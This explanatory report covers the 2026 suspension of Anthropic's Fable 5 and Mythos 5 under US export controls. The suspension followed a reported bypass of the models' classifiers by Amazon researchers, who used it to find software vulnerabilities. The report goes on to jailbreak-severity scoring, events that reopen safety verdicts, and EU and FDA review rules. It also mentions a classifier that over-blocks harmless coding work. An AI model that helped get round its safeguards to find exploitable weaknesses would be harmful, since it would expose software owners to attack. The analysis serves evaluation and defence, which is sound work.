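| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department imposes export controls, and Anthropic suspends both models |
| 26 June | The government lets some US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
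| 30 June | The department lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns with a new classifier |

The order came in a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. The Straits Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* reports that the letter required a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use either model, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) adds that the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and that the order also applied to the company's own foreign staff. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationalities in real time, so it suspended access for all users.

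In the letter, Lutnick cited laws on exporting civilian technology that a hostile country's military intelligence could use, but he didn't explain why the controls were necessary. An unnamed official cited in CNA's *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced AI models, Axios reports* said the department acted after another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos. In Lawrence (2026), *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official blamed the way Anthropic responded to the government's concerns.

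The other company was Amazon, whose researchers had got Fable 5 to identify software weaknesses. Amazon has said little in public. In a statement quoted in Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model*, a spokesperson said that governments often ask the company for advice on security risks and that it doesn't share the details. A source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for its opinion of the model.

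The accounts of the final day conflict. Officials told the Wall Street Journal that they had spent nearly 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. A source familiar with Anthropic's position told Fortune that the company got 90 minutes to remove it, with no earlier warning of a national security threat. Punto Informatico's *Claude Mythos 5 e Fable 5* reports the view of David Sacks, a former adviser to the Trump administration, that the government had asked for a fix and Anthropic had done nothing. Semafor reported that officials also suspected a group linked to China of using the same bypass, but the basis for this suspicion was unclear, and Anthropic disputed it.

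### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic answered that the bypass was narrow and that weaker models could do the same. It argued that no leading developer could release anything new if regulators recalled models over such findings. The head of Luta Security said the researchers had used prompts meant for testing defences, so they hadn't performed a jailbreak.

In safety-case terms, the bypass disproved a lower-level claim, that the classifiers would block requests of this kind. Anthropic's reply defended a higher-level claim, that Fable 5 gives attackers nothing they couldn't get elsewhere. The comparison with weaker models supports that claim only for the tasks in Amazon's report, and a government worried about national security would also want to know about harder tasks.

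Anthropic trained a new classifier against the technique anyway, and acknowledges that it flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The change therefore reopened the verdict on whether the model was good enough for the work, as well as the verdict on safety. A team that had found Fable 5 good enough for fault diagnosis in early June had to test it again in July, because its score for that kind of work had fallen sharply on Mercor's test.

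When the controls ended, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on standards and releases, and report malicious activity, according to The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*. In a public post quoted in CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, he described the two weeks of joint work as analysing and approving Fable 5. He didn't say in either statement what test the model had passed, so other developers would struggle to learn from the case what kind of bypass leads to a suspension or what evidence ends one.

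### Scoring a bypass

Anthropic reached a similar conclusion and began drafting a common standard with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The table shows how a jailbreak scores low or high on the four criteria in the June proposal.

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | It greatly speeds up even experts |
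| Breadth | It works for a narrow set of tasks | It works for many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes specialist knowledge | Anyone can find it online |

For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that somebody is using to cause devastating damage to power grids or banks, Anthropic promised to start deploying preliminary defences as soon as it had confirmed the severity. It also planned to have a team watch the main reporting channels around the clock.

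By Anthropic's account, Amazon's bypass would get a low score for capability gain. Anthropic didn't publish scores for the other criteria, and the June proposal doesn't explain how to combine the scores. This leaves unclear how to rate a bypass that is easy to find and use but gives little help.

The scores can also change while the jailbreak stays the same. Capability gain falls when other developers release stronger models, and discoverability rises when somebody posts the technique online. A jailbreak that nobody considered urgent in June could be urgent by August, so the developer should rescore old ones from time to time.

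By September, Anthropic was using the idea in its own verdicts, reporting that it had found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for Fable 5.1. This claim is narrower and more plausible than saying that nobody can bypass the safeguards.

Less than three months after the suspension, Anthropic also stopped blocking searches for weaknesses in source code, which were most of what Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to do. The classifiers still block some harmless work, less often than Fable 5's did at launch but more often than Opus 5's. Restrictions can therefore loosen as well as tighten after a review, and users need to know when that happens.

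### What should reopen a verdict

Some events make an old verdict doubtful even if nobody has yet seen the system do anything new.

| Event | Why the old verdict may be wrong | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The developer changes the model | It may have gained or lost skills | Repeat the main tests on the new version |
| Elicitation improves | Earlier failures may have come from poor prompts or too small a budget | Retry the tasks that the system failed |
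| The system gets new tools | It may be able to look up what it didn't know | Test the model and tools together |
| Somebody reports a bypass | The safeguards let through more than the evaluator thought | Try the technique on harder tasks |
| The role or the users change | The old tests covered different work or less skilled people | Rewrite the task list and the threat |
| Time passes | Several small changes may have gone unnoticed | Run a fresh sample of tests |

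News about other systems or earlier tests can also prompt a reassessment. In September, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk posed by misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after recent disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

If the argument for a verdict is set out step by step, an evaluator can find the claims that an event affects instead of starting again. Giving the coding assistant web access, for example, casts doubt on its old test results but not on the company's reasons for worrying about network mapping. A better way of prompting may affect every inability verdict the evaluator has issued, including those carried over to other models.

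It helps if the verdict lists what would reopen it. The record for the coding assistant might end, "This verdict lapses on 1 September, or earlier if the developer changes the model, the company gives it web access, or anyone gets a working network-listing program from it." A named person should watch for these events and have the authority to withdraw the system. Clymer and colleagues recommend that outside auditors keep investigating whether a safety case still holds, and that certificates end immediately if new evidence invalidates the case.

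### Duties to review in Europe and the United States

Developers that sign the safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to writing a model report that explains why they consider a model's most serious risks acceptable and what conditions would make that explanation invalid. They must update the report when they have reasonable grounds to think something has materially undermined the explanation. The code's examples include further training, new tools, more computing power at the time of use, changes in how the model is used, serious incidents or near misses, and better evaluation methods.

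If the developer plans to change the model in a way that calls for an update, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. It must also update the report on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when the model hasn't changed. The code also allows verdicts to carry over. A developer can do less work on a model that scores no higher on relevant benchmarks than a reference model already judged acceptable, provided no known difference between them is likely to increase the risk.

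US rules for AI medical devices handle planned changes differently. A manufacturer normally needs a new review from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, the law has let manufacturers ask the FDA to approve some changes in advance, in a predetermined change control plan. Under FDA guidance, the plan should describe each planned change, include a protocol for making and testing it, and assess its risks and benefits. Once the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without another submission, but a significant change outside the plan needs a new review.

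The EU code lists events that reopen a verdict, while the FDA's plan identifies changes that can be made without reopening it, as long as the device passes the agreed tests. The FDA's approach suits a device with one well-defined purpose, such as finding tumours on scans. It is harder to apply to a general-purpose model, because nobody can list in advance everything that further training might teach it. The plan also covers only the manufacturer's own changes, so it does not help detect a bypass that outsiders discover.

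A business could still use both approaches for a narrow role. The company with the coding assistant might agree with its developer that, after small changes to the standing instructions, they need only rerun the 46 attempts at finding out-of-date software and see at most one failure. A new model, web access or a reported bypass would require retesting the whole task list.
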